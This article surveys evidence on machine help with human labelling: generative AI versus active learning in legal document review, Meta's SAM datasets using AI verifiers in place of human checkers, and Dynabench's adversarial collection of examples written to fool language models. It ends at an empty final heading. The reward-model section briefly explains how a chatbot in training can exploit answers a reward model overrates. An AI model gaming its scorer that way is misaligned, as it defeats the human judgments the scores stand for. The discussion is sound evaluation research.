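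Some judges now require the wider sample. In lawsuits over insulin prices and over assaults on Uber passengers, judges rejected plans to sample only the discarded documents, according to an ACEDS article. Its author has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both.

### The dispute over generative AI

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of active learning and generative AI. Robert Keeling and his colleagues took 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales alone was not enough.

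A team of 24 contract lawyers reviewed the documents in the order chosen by an active learning tool from the software company Relativity, which took 1,123 hours. Separately, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, and the tool labelled every document. This took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, Keeling reports in *Results Are In*. An expert who had not seen either set of labels then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones:

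| | Recall | 95% interval for recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers with active learning | 64% | 52–75% | 39% |
| Generative AI | 88% | 78–94% | 29% |

The usual sample of discards had suggested that the contract lawyers' recall was 100%. It contained no relevant documents because the missing ones were among those the lawyers had read and rejected. The Redgrave team therefore attributed the 64% to the whole process, including the people, not just the algorithm.

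Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the two recall figures are not comparable. For active learning, a document counted as found only if the tool selected it and a contract lawyer then accepted it. For generative AI, the tool's selection was enough. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools:

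| What counts as found | Active learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the tool and accepted by a contract lawyer | 64% | 59.5% |
| Selected by the tool | 97% | 88% |

The contract lawyers' decisions would have removed about a third of the relevant documents that either tool had selected. The lawyers overcorrected, as people did in the experiments on AI suggestions.

The active learning tool's 97% is less impressive because the tool showed the lawyers 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. Only about 9% of those would have been relevant by the expert's standard. The generative tool selected roughly 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using everything the active learning tool selected would probably cost too much.

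A third method gives them a better argument. It is a version of continuous active learning that labels most documents by itself. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, and it performed about as well as the generative tool. Once the text had been converted into numbers, training and labelling took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. At the contract lawyers' pace, 2,000 labels would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, more than the 18 hours for generative AI but far less than 1,123.

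Cormack and Grossman also point out that the expert and the contract lawyers judged relevance differently. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. The generative tool may have scored well partly because the person who wrote its instructions happened to interpret the rules as the expert did.

Keeling's case rests on more than the 88%. Companies commonly pay contract lawyers to make these decisions, so a comparison with that whole process is useful to them, even if they learn little about the algorithms from it. The lawyers did not know they were part of a study, according to *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), a statement from Cimplifi, which employed them. Keeling also argues that in a high-stakes case, finding more relevant documents can justify reading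 more irrelevant ones.

Some of Cormack and Grossman's own figures support him. They measured overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. On a stricter setting, the generative tool's overlap with the expert was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for their method and 0.32 for the contract lawyers. On the broad setting that produced 88% recall, the tool's overlap was only 0.28.

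So generative AI probably matched the older methods in this study with much less human work, but the study does not show that it searches better. The evidence comes from one set of documents about a scandal that the model's training data may well have covered, and the sample contained 73 relevant documents. Both sides also have an interest in the result. Cormack and Grossman developed the rival method, and Keeling's article appeared on Relativity's website. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what the generative tool would cost beyond a basic allowance.

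The expert's labels were not perfect either. After the blind review, the Redgrave team showed him 151 documents that he had rejected and the generative tool had accepted, along with the tool's reasons and citations. He relabelled ten as relevant. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron calculates that, if these changes were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

Keeling presents the ten changes as evidence that AI can help an expert catch mistakes. Cameron objects that the tool's reasons may have persuaded the expert without being correct, since no second expert checked the new answers. The team also did not show the expert the tool's reasons for rejecting documents he had accepted, so he could only change his mind in one direction. Cameron proposes repeating the test in both directions and having an independent expert judge whether each change was an improvement.

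## Meta's Segment Anything datasets: replacing human checkers in stages

Slow and unreliable human checking was also a problem for Meta when it built datasets of outlined objects. Its models could propose outlines quickly, but people had to check them. In 2025 its researchers described how they had handed most of the checking to other models.

Segmentation means marking which pixels in an image belong to an object, and the result is called a mask. An annotator can draw a box around a bicycle in a few seconds, but a mask has to follow the handlebars, the saddle and the gaps between the spokes.

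*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators took 14 seconds per outline with a model's help. That was 6.5 times faster than the labelling of COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, which implies about 90 seconds per outline by hand. Drawing the 1.1 billion outlines in Meta's first dataset by hand at that speed would have taken 28 million hours. Some objects are quicker to outline. In a test in *SurgSLOT* (2025), one annotator outlined three surgical instruments a minute by hand and 26 a minute with a model's help.

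### The first two projects

Meta's first project moved from assisted to fully automatic outlining in three stages. At first, annotators clicked on an object, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) drew an outline that they could fix with more clicks or a digital brush. The team retrained SAM six times on the new outlines, and the average time per outline fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Next, SAM outlined the objects it could detect with high confidence, and annotators outlined the rest. Their average time rose back to 34 seconds per outline because the remaining objects were harder. Finally, SAM outlined everything in 11 million images by itself, and the team published only these automatic outlines.

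To check the quality of SAM's outlines, Meta had professional annotators improve all of them in 500 random images. In 94% of cases, the old and new versions overlapped by more than 90%. Mintun and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates of 85–91% for the overlap between two people's outlines. The comparison favours SAM, because the annotators started from its outlines and edited them with its help. The 94% therefore measures how often they made only small changes, and the treebank experiments showed that people leave some errors uncorrected. The check also didn't cover objects that SAM had missed.

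Another of the team's results resembles the bias towards particular taggers. A model trained on LVIS, another collection of outlined photographs, scored higher than SAM against LVIS's labels, but people who rated both models' outlines preferred SAM's. Mintun and colleagues think the other model had learned quirks of the LVIS labels, such as outlines that never contain holes.

The second project, in *SAM 2* (2024), extended the method to video, where an annotator has to follow an object from frame to frame. Each frame took 37.8 seconds with the original SAM, and 4.5 seconds once a new model, SAM 2, could carry an outline forward through the video. About 89% of the faster outlines closely matched those from the slower method, but for small objects only 73% did.

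SAM 2 generated 70% of the published object tracks without an annotator's help, but a separate group of people still had to approve each one. For the test videos, the team returned to its earlier, slower method to keep SAM 2's biases out of the data used to test it.

### The SAM 3 pipeline

The third model, SAM 3, came out in November 2025. A user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model should outline every matching object. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how they produced the training data:

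1. One set of models looks at an image and proposes phrases for what is in it.
2. Another model proposes outlines for each phrase.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each outline. It must fit the phrase and have no holes or missing pieces.
4. A checker looks at the accepted outlines together and decides whether they cover every instance of the phrase.
5. If they do, the label is finished. If not, a person adds, removes or edits outlines.

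Suppose a photograph shows three yellow school buses, and the model outlines two of them and a taxi. The quality check should remove the taxi, and the completeness check should reveal the missing bus, which a person then outlines. Annotators can also discard phrases too vague to outline, such as "sunlight".

Many phrases describe things that are not in the image, so the right answer is to outline nothing. The team looked for phrases of this kind that fooled the current version of SAM 3. For a photograph of a grey Siamese cat, a program might suggest "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and the team kept the phrase if SAM 3 outlined the Siamese anyway. In a test with up to 30 per image, these phrases greatly improved the model's ability to tell whether something was present.

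The work had four phases, and the last one covered video. The team also used the tools from the third phase to label a large extra dataset without people:

| | Who checked | Images or videos | Pairs of image (or video) and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | People | 1.2 million | 4.3 million |
| Phase 2 | People and AI verifiers | 2.4 million | 122 million |
| Phase 3 | Mainly AI verifiers | 1.6 million | 19.5 million |
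| Phase 4 | People | 52,500 videos | 134,000 |
| Extra dataset | AI verifiers only | 39.4 million | 1.7 billion |

In the first phase, the team used existing models, including SAM 2, to propose outlines. It then trained SAM 3 on the results and retrained it 13 times over the next two phases. Phase 2 grew so much partly because AI verifiers could check phrases for objects absent from an image with almost no human work. Phase 2 had about 50 phrases per image, compared with fewer than four in phase 1. In phase 3, the team moved on to harder material, such as crowded scenes and rare objects, and increased the number of sources from five to 15.

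People went back to checking the labels for video, which is harder to label. The team chose crowded clips and clips where the model was likely to lose track of objects, so that annotators spent their time on probable failures.

### How human decisions trained the verifiers

In phase 1, people accepted or rejected millions of outlines and judged whether sets of outlines were complete. The team used these decisions to train Llama 3.2, a Meta model that can read text and images, to do both checks.

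Each training example was a multiple-choice question. It showed the image with the outlines or boxes marked on it, the phrase, and a condensed version of the annotators' guidelines. Quality questions had five possible answers and completeness questions had six, and the model learned to choose the answer the person had chosen.

Correction work supplied more examples. An outline a person added by hand served as an example of a good outline, and a finished image served as an example of a complete image. The team trained one general verifier on more than 200 million examples from all these sources. The team then made two specialist verifiers, one for each check, using about 10 million of the best human decisions.

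To compare the verifiers with people, the team took items that several annotators had checked. It set one annotator's answer aside and used the majority of the others as the gold label. Then it scored both the set-aside answer and the verifier's:

| | Quality check | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| AI verifier | 77.7% | 81.1% |

The verifiers were about as good as a person by this measure, but that is a low standard, because a typical annotator disagreed with the others on a quarter of the quality decisions. Some of these disagreements have no right answer. For example, annotators might reasonably differ on whether an outline of a "person" should include their backpack.

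A model can also score well on this measure by predicting what most annotators say, even when most of them are wrong. Suppose annotators share a misconception about 10% of outlines, and each annotator also departs from the usual answer at random 20% of the time. A verifier that always gives the usual answer will agree with a large majority every time, whereas a person will agree only 80% of the time. The verifier is more accurate than the person because it makes no random slips, but its measured accuracy is 100% even though it is wrong on 10% of outlines.

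A verifier that is wrong on more than a fifth of outlines can still improve the data a lot. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 outlines, of which 100 are bad, and the verifier gets 22% of both good and bad ones wrong. It accepts 702 good outlines and 22 bad ones, so the share of bad outlines falls from 10% to 3%. It also rejects 198 good outlines. Unlike overcorrection by a human reviewer, these rejections mostly add work rather than errors, because a rejected outline leaves a gap and the image should go to a person.

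This only works if the completeness check detects the gap. It also means the two kinds of mistake have different consequences, because a bad outline that the verifier accepts may go straight into the training data. The accuracy figures above combine both kinds.

### Where the time savings came from

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink. Neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on this subject. These are the average human working times for each pair of image and phrase:

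| Method | Thing is present | Thing is absent | Actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start from the phrase alone | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| People start from SAM 3's outlines | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People do both checks, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI verifiers do both checks, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

The verifiers cut the average time from 50 to 23 seconds, which is why Meta says they more than doubled throughput. But about 21 of the 27 seconds saved came from phrases for things that were not in the image, which made up 88.5% of the data. When the thing was present, the verifiers saved only about a quarter of the time, because people still had to fix the outlines. If the data had been split evenly between present and absent things, the average would have fallen by a third, from about 118 to 79 seconds.

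On its own, showing people SAM 3's suggested outlines saved only four seconds out of 90, much less than pre-labelling saved at the Penn Treebank. Splitting the job into separate checks saved far more time, even when people did all the checks.

In video, the same approach made people slower but their labels more complete. They spent 54 minutes on each phrase when they checked and corrected the model's proposals, compared with 38 minutes when they started from the phrase alone, but they found 9% more objects.

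### Training with and without human labels

The researchers also tested how much the different kinds of data improved SAM 3. They used a score with a maximum of 100 that combines two abilities: recognising whether something is in the image, and outlining it accurately. These results come from a smaller version of the model:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 23.7 |
| Existing datasets + labels made without people | 32.8 |
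| Existing datasets + labels made with people's help | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |

Labels made without people clearly helped compared with existing data alone, but they added much less once the team had its own labels from phases 1 to 3. 1% of the labels from those phases raised the score to 34.0, slightly more than the 32.8 from hundreds of millions of automatic labels.

That comparison puts the automatic labels at a disadvantage, because they covered fewer subjects than the test did. On ordinary web images, which both kinds of data covered, 4% of the labels made with people's help scored 35.4 and the automatic labels scored 34.5, even though the automatic set was about 130 times as large.

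AI verifiers had checked most of the labels in both groups, so these results don't show how human checking compares with AI checking. The main difference is that people corrected the failures in only one group. Carion and colleagues blame the lack of correction for the lower quality of the automatic labels.

A second experiment isolates the effect of checking more clearly. The team removed all food and drink data from the training of SAM 3 and the verifiers, then prepared three versions of new food and drink data. In the first, nobody checked SAM 3's outlines. In the second, AI verifiers removed bad outlines and incomplete labels. In the third, people did the checks and corrected the failures.

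Unchecked outlines helped only a little. Data from the AI verifiers was slightly worse than data from people at first, but caught up as the amount grew. This is the best evidence that AI checking can replace people on a new subject. However, the data caught up only when the team mixed in an equal amount of its general data, which people had helped to make. Without it, the automatic labels stayed further behind.

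### Checking what is missing, and testing against people

On new subjects, the quality verifier was usually as good as a person even before it had seen any new examples, but the completeness verifier was usually worse than a person until the team gave it thousands of new human labels.

A likely reason is that the quality check concerns an object already marked in the image, while the completeness check requires the verifier to search the whole image for unmarked objects and recognise them in unfamiliar forms. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they estimate recall. A few thousand labels is a small number compared with the millions in phase 1, but a team has to know that it needs them.

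The team used human annotators, rather than AI verifiers, as the final authority in its main test. Three trained annotators separately answered each phrase in the SA-Co/Gold part of the benchmark, except that many phrases naming something absent from the image had only one annotator. A model's answer is scored against the closest human answer, so it doesn't lose points for a reasonable interpretation that only one annotator shared.

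This rule raises the scores a great deal. The researchers got 55.5 when they scored two randomly chosen annotators against each other, and 76.2 when they chose the two who agreed best on each item. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on the whole benchmark under this generous rule, and the matching estimate for people is 72.8. The 55.5 is not a fair comparison because it was calculated without the rule.

The annotators may also not have been fully independent of SAM 3. Carion and colleagues write in one place that the three annotators drew their outlines from scratch without seeing SAM 3's answers. In another, they describe annotators first accepting or rejecting proposed outlines, after which only incomplete cases went to manual work. If the second account is right for much of the test, SAM 3's score may be inflated in the same way as the taggers' scores were.

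### When the labeller and the verifier share a blind spot

Suppose SAM 3 outlines glasses of milk when the phrase is "kefir", a fermented milk drink. If the verifier can't tell the two apart either, it accepts the outlines, and no person sees them. The next version of SAM 3 then trains on glasses of milk labelled "kefir" and becomes more confident in the mistake. The project instructed its human annotators to research unfamiliar words, so they had a better chance of catching this.

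SAM 3 and its verifiers may share some blind spots, because both were trained on the work of the same pool of annotators, and SAM 3 was also trained on labels that the verifiers had accepted. But they are different kinds of model with different earlier training, which should reduce the overlap.

The verifiers are far from sharing all of SAM 3's errors. When the researchers used them to filter SAM 3's answers on the benchmark, the model's score rose from 54.0 to 62.3, closing almost half the gap to people. The gain was largest for phrases that test attributes, such as "pink rose" and "red rose", where the score rose from 54 to 71. In crowded scenes, it rose only from 60 to 63. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from objects that SAM 3 missed, since a verifier can reject an outline but can't draw one.

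However, Carion and colleagues do not give the most useful number, which is the error rate for training labels that AI verifiers accepted and no person saw. To find it, people would have to label a random sample of those images from scratch. At 90 seconds each, 2,000 pairs would take 50 hours, which is very little for a project of this size. The contractor that employed the annotators rechecked about 10% of their work on average, so the team evidently saw the value of audits.

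Outsiders can't easily do the audit themselves. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) lists the model, code and evaluation data as released, but not the new training labels.

An audit of a different dataset, a collection of scanned documents called RVL-CDIP that are sorted by type, shows that automatic checks can miss most labelling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review that took seven annotators about two years and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method had estimated an error rate of only 2–6% and found 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels. It relied on a model that had trained on the same labels and learned their consistent mistakes.

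Meta's verifiers are probably better than this, because they learned from direct judgments of quality rather than from the labels alone. But they have the same weakness if the judgments contain consistent mistakes.

### AI verifiers and reward models

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs. To make one for a chatbot, developers typically show raters two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

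Meta's verifiers are much like AI evaluators trained on human judgments. In both cases, people judge a sample of a model's work, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions replace human judgments on more work than people could check. The second model can be more consistent than a single rater, but it can also learn mistakes that raters share.

Tests of reward models can contain mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the original preference labels reappear in later tests, after people have begun to treat the labels as settled. Some items also have no clear best answer. In RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the "better" answer is sometimes very short, while the "worse" one is detailed but contains a planted flaw. A rater could reasonably prefer the detailed answer. Written rules about what made an outline acceptable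 helped Meta's annotators, but they still disagreed in some cases.

The biggest difference is that a chatbot in training keeps changing after it is scored, in whatever way raises its score, so it can find and exploit answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs, independently each time. A system that tries 14 different bad outputs has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through, and with 100 tries the chance is over 99%. Training has a similar effect, though it is not literally a series of retries.

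SAM 3 was under much less pressure of this kind because the team trained it to copy accepted outlines, not to search for whatever the verifiers would accept. Errors that the verifiers tended to accept could still build up over 13 rounds of retraining, but more slowly.

In Meta's process, a person usually corrected any label that a verifier judged incomplete, and the correction became new training data. A low score from a reward model makes a chatbot less likely to write similar answers, but normally nobody corrects the answer itself. Meta therefore kept collecting human judgments on the cases that were hardest for its models, whereas developers using a reward model get such judgments only if they go back to raters.

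People can outline a bus without help, so Meta could test its verifiers against human work on any subject it chose. Developers can test a reward model the same way when it scores short, simple answers, but not when it scores the difficult work that recursive reward modelling is meant for.

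## Dynabench: people writing examples to fool a model

While building SAM 3, Meta's researchers looked for phrases that fooled the current version of the model. Five years earlier, in September 2020, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) had opened Dynabench, a web platform for adversarial data collection.

The platform was a response to a problem with standard tests of language models, which are fixed sets of examples with gold labels. Models were reaching human scores on new tests faster and faster, but even models with excellent scores still failed on simple new examples. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), reaching human scores took about 18 years for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about six for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and only about one for GLUE, a group of language tests.

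One reason is that fixed tests often contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads a passage and a separate sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a model that saw only the hypothesis. It got about 72% right on SNLI, a popular test, where guessing would get about 33%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them, probably including more words like "not" in the incorrect ones.

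### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues worked out their procedure before Dynabench opened, and their data became the starting point for its language inference task:

1. A writer sees a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
2. The writer submits a hypothesis that fits the label.
3. The model labels the hypothesis, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
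4. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it picks another label, the writer explains what they think went wrong.
5. Two other people check each example that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The team discards examples whose label the checkers don't confirm.
6. The team trains a new model on the examples collected so far, and the next round's writers try to fool that one.

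Writers earn a bonus for each example that fools the model and passes the check.

One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The target label was "definitely incorrect", and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this "definitely correct". Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, and the other thought the passage left the matter open.

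Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that checkers confirm divided by the number of examples people submit. Suppose writers submit 500 examples, and the model disagrees with the writer on 100. Checkers confirm the writer's label on 60 and reject the other 40, because the writer was wrong or the example has no clear answer. The validated error rate is 60 / 500, or 12%. Without the check, the measured rate would have been 100 / 500, or 20%.

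Failed attempts count in the total, so a writer who fools the model on the fifth try contributes one error in five examples. The error rate therefore depends on the writers' skill and persistence as well as on the model. It is also a poor guide to how often the model fails on ordinary text.

People had held similar contests before Dynabench. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged people to find a model's "unknown unknowns", the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses. In a 2017 competition called Build It, Break It, some teams built language models and others tried to break them. The idea came from a computer security contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It. Researchers at Facebook later used the method to improve a filter for offensive chat messages. Meta AI credits several of these projects and presents Dynabench's scale and its use of one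 platform for many tasks as new.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers tried to fool BERT, a language model from Google. In the next two, they tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT from Facebook, and the software picked one of a group of RoBERTa models at random for each attempt.

| Round | Model to fool | Examples | Errors before checking | Confirmed errors | Average time per confirmed error |
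|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.3 min |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 min |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.7 min |

The slight rise in the third round comes from new kinds of text, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9%.

Checking became more important as the models improved. Checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in the first round, but only about half in the other two. When a model is usually right, a larger share of its disagreements with people comes from people's mistakes or from examples with no clear answer. Without the check, the error rate reported in the later rounds would have been about double the true one.

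The model agreed with the writer on roughly 138,000 of the 169,000 examples, and these went into the training data unchecked. The test sets contain only examples that fooled a model and passed the check. A linguist read 500 examples from each round and considered just 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

RoBERTa, trained on ordinary data, scored above 90% on two ordinary tests. It scored 25% and 22%, worse than guessing, on the test sets from the second and third rounds. After training on data from all three rounds, it scored 49% and 44% on those sets, and its scores on the ordinary tests did not fall. Training on the new examples also raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%.

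However, a version of the retrained model given only the hypothesis scored 46% and 43% on the same two test sets. Including the passage added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are extremely hard. But the hypothesis-only scores had also risen, from 29% and 32%, so some of the apparent progress probably came from new clues in how people wrote the hypotheses.

### Dynabench's first four tasks

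Dynabench opened with language inference and three other tasks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, give these figures:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 34% |
| Positive, negative or neutral opinion | 3 | 19,975 | 35% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 44% |

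The rates are not comparable across tasks because the models and instructions differed. The rate for language inference is also hard to reconcile with the overall confirmed error rate of 9.5% in Adversarial NLI, which supplied nearly all of the language inference examples. Even if all thousand or so new examples had fooled the model, the combined rate would be about 10%, so Kiela and colleagues must have counted errors or examples differently.

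The teams adapted the method to each task. For question answering, a writer fooled the model if its answer overlapped too little with the writer's. For opinions, *DynaSent* (2020) compared two ways of getting examples. Some people wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until the model got it wrong. The edited sentences were more varied. The paper suggests starting a new round when a model scores about as well as individual people do against the majority's labels.

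Vidgen and colleagues ran the hate speech task with trained annotators because they considered it too complex for crowdworkers. For about half of the entries after the first round, the annotators also wrote a second version with a small change that reversed the correct label. A model trained on these pairs learns which words matter and can less easily rely on a group's name, since the name can appear in both versions.

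### A randomised test of the training data

The researchers hoped that the examples would also be good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised experiment. They showed crowdworkers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each, with the answers highlighted in the text. They assigned the 741 people who wrote questions at random to one of three conditions:

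- writing questions to fool BERT
- writing questions to fool ELECTRA, a slightly more accurate model
- writing questions with no model involved.

All three groups saw the same passages and earned $0.75 per passage. Those facing a model got another $0.15 for every question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 50,000 questions per group.

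Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. Two questions picked at random from the five went into the second, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and two random questions from the group without a model went into the third. The researchers trained several models on each set, sometimes adding 23,100 existing questions.

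They used two kinds of tests. Three came from *Beat the AI* (2020), an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool models. The other twelve covered a wide range of material, including biomedical questions, news and school textbooks. Here are RoBERTa's average scores, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Adversarial tests, with existing questions added | Other tests | Other tests, with existing questions added |
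|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 33.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Existing questions only | – | 26.7 | – | 46.6 |

Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones raised its score on the adversarial tests by about nine points. On the other tests, the questions that had fooled BERT were clearly the worst training data. Adding them to the existing questions lowered the average score from 46.6 to 42.2, although it gave the model about 50% more training data.

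The random selection did much better, averaging only 1.3 points below the ordinary questions on the twelve other tests. The gap grows to 2.6 points without DROP, one of the twelve, which was itself an adversarial collection. The losses were larger when BERT was the model being trained. On nine of the twelve tests, training it on ordinary questions gave statistically significantly better results than training it on questions that had fooled it.

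The questions people wrote help explain the losses. People soon noticed what BERT was good at and asked about it less. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. A model trained on the successful questions therefore has few examples about dates to learn from.

Wrong answers from the question writers are another likely cause. Checkers looked at only about 20% of the questions, and if a writer highlights the wrong answer, a model that finds the right one counts as fooled. BERT failed on roughly 13,600 of the 50,000 questions. If 5% of all the questions had wrong answers, nearly all of those 2,500 would be among the 13,600. About 18% of the questions in the "successful" set would then have wrong answers, compared with 5% in the random selection.

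### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so their writers never faced a model retrained on examples that had fooled it. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of language inference. To make this feasible, they used just ten passages and asked only whether each hypothesis followed from its passage.

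The researchers also had three groups of writers. One worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, which took about a day. Checkers then labelled every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept a hypothesis if all three checkers, or at least four out of five, agreed on its label.

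For the test, eight experts wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, with no model involved. Crowdworkers labelled 93.2% of them correctly.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples were the best training data. After that, a model trained on them stopped improving, while the adversarial examples continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples from the group with the retrained opponent scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which must have scored about 79%. The model trained on examples from the group with the unchanging opponent scored between the two.

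People writing against the retrained model had to keep finding new kinds of example. In the last round, a writer without a model submitted "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", while one facing the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." Hypotheses written against the retrained model were longer and more varied, and contained fewer clues to the label. Wallace and colleagues think a few hundred such examples are hard to learn from, but several thousand cover the task better than ordinary ones.

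Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair comparison would set 20 ordinary rounds against ten adversarial ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial examples better value, because adding more ordinary examples had almost stopped helping.

The benefits also carried over to a different model, ALBERT. It scored 85.8% after training on the retrained-opponent group's examples and 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones. The gap is smaller than RoBERTa's, but it is in the opposite direction to Lowell and colleagues' active learning results, where data chosen for one model often hurt another.

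More rounds and an improving model explain part of the better result, but the test was also more favourable. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on the same ten passages that people had written about, whereas most of Kaushik and colleagues' tests used different material. On Wallace and colleagues' two outside tests, none of the three sets of examples gave an advantage, and the models did about as well as before training on the new data. Unlike in the earlier experiment, adversarial examples didn't do worse on outside tests, but there is still no evidence of a general improvement.

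### Objections to using the examples as a test

A test made of one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. They are equally accurate overall, but on a test made of A's 100 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. A test made of B's failures would reverse the scores.

Adversarial NLI shows the effect. On ordinary tests, BERT scores about 86% and RoBERTa about 91%. But on the third-round examples, BERT scored 33% after training on the first two rounds, while the RoBERTa model that people had been trying to fool scored 20%.

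Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, worry that adversarial collection could reward researchers with a higher ranking for building a model that makes different mistakes from the model used to collect the examples, even if it makes just as many. Researchers might do this by avoiding the data the original model was trained on. Adversarial collection can also remove from the test whatever the original model already does well, so a later model could lose one of those skills without scoring lower.

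Kiela and colleagues accept that this is a real risk and suggest having people try to fool a mixture of models. Adversarial NLI's later rounds used several models, but they were all versions of RoBERTa that differed only in the random numbers used in training. RoBERTa still did much worse than BERT, so a useful mixture needs models that differ more. Dynabench's fourth round of language inference used two different model designs. Kiela and colleagues also admit that a mixture can't include models that don't exist yet.

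Phang, Chen and colleagues (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021) looked for the same bias with more models. On Adversarial NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions, nearly every model scored lower when people had written the examples to fool a stronger model. The target model's own score tended to drop most, but the researchers tested only two of the target models, so they draw no firm conclusion.

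They have much more evidence about a cheaper method, in which an algorithm removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. They tried this with each of 18 models. On one language inference test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering based on the strongest model. The scores were then so close together that the rankings became unstable. Almost every model also fell several places in the rankings when the filter was based on that model.

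Annotators had also disagreed more often on the examples that survived the filter. A model might fail on such an example because it is hard, has no clear answer or has the wrong gold label. Dynabench's checkers should catch many of the bad labels, which is a clear advantage of the more expensive method.

Another objection is that people who are paid to trick a model write strange sentences. Kiela and colleagues again accept the point and recommend training and testing on ordinary examples as well. They also argue that the worst case matters more than the average one when people depend on a system. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) repeats the concern that adversarial examples may give too much weight to rare events. It adds that most Dynabench tasks reported no human score, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score means a weak model or an unreasonable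 test.

Examples for Adversarial NLI cost about $1 each to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary collections. Kiela and colleagues hope that the tests will last longer and so be worth the money. Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger fixed tests with more careful labels, but they estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

The two sides partly agree. Bowman and Dahl support occasional contests in which people try to fool each of several models, to see which is hardest to fool. Each model then faces examples aimed at its own weaknesses, so none has an unfair advantage. Dynabench's validated error rate can also be used to compare models in this way, as long as equally skilled people spend the same effort on each one.

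### What became of the platform

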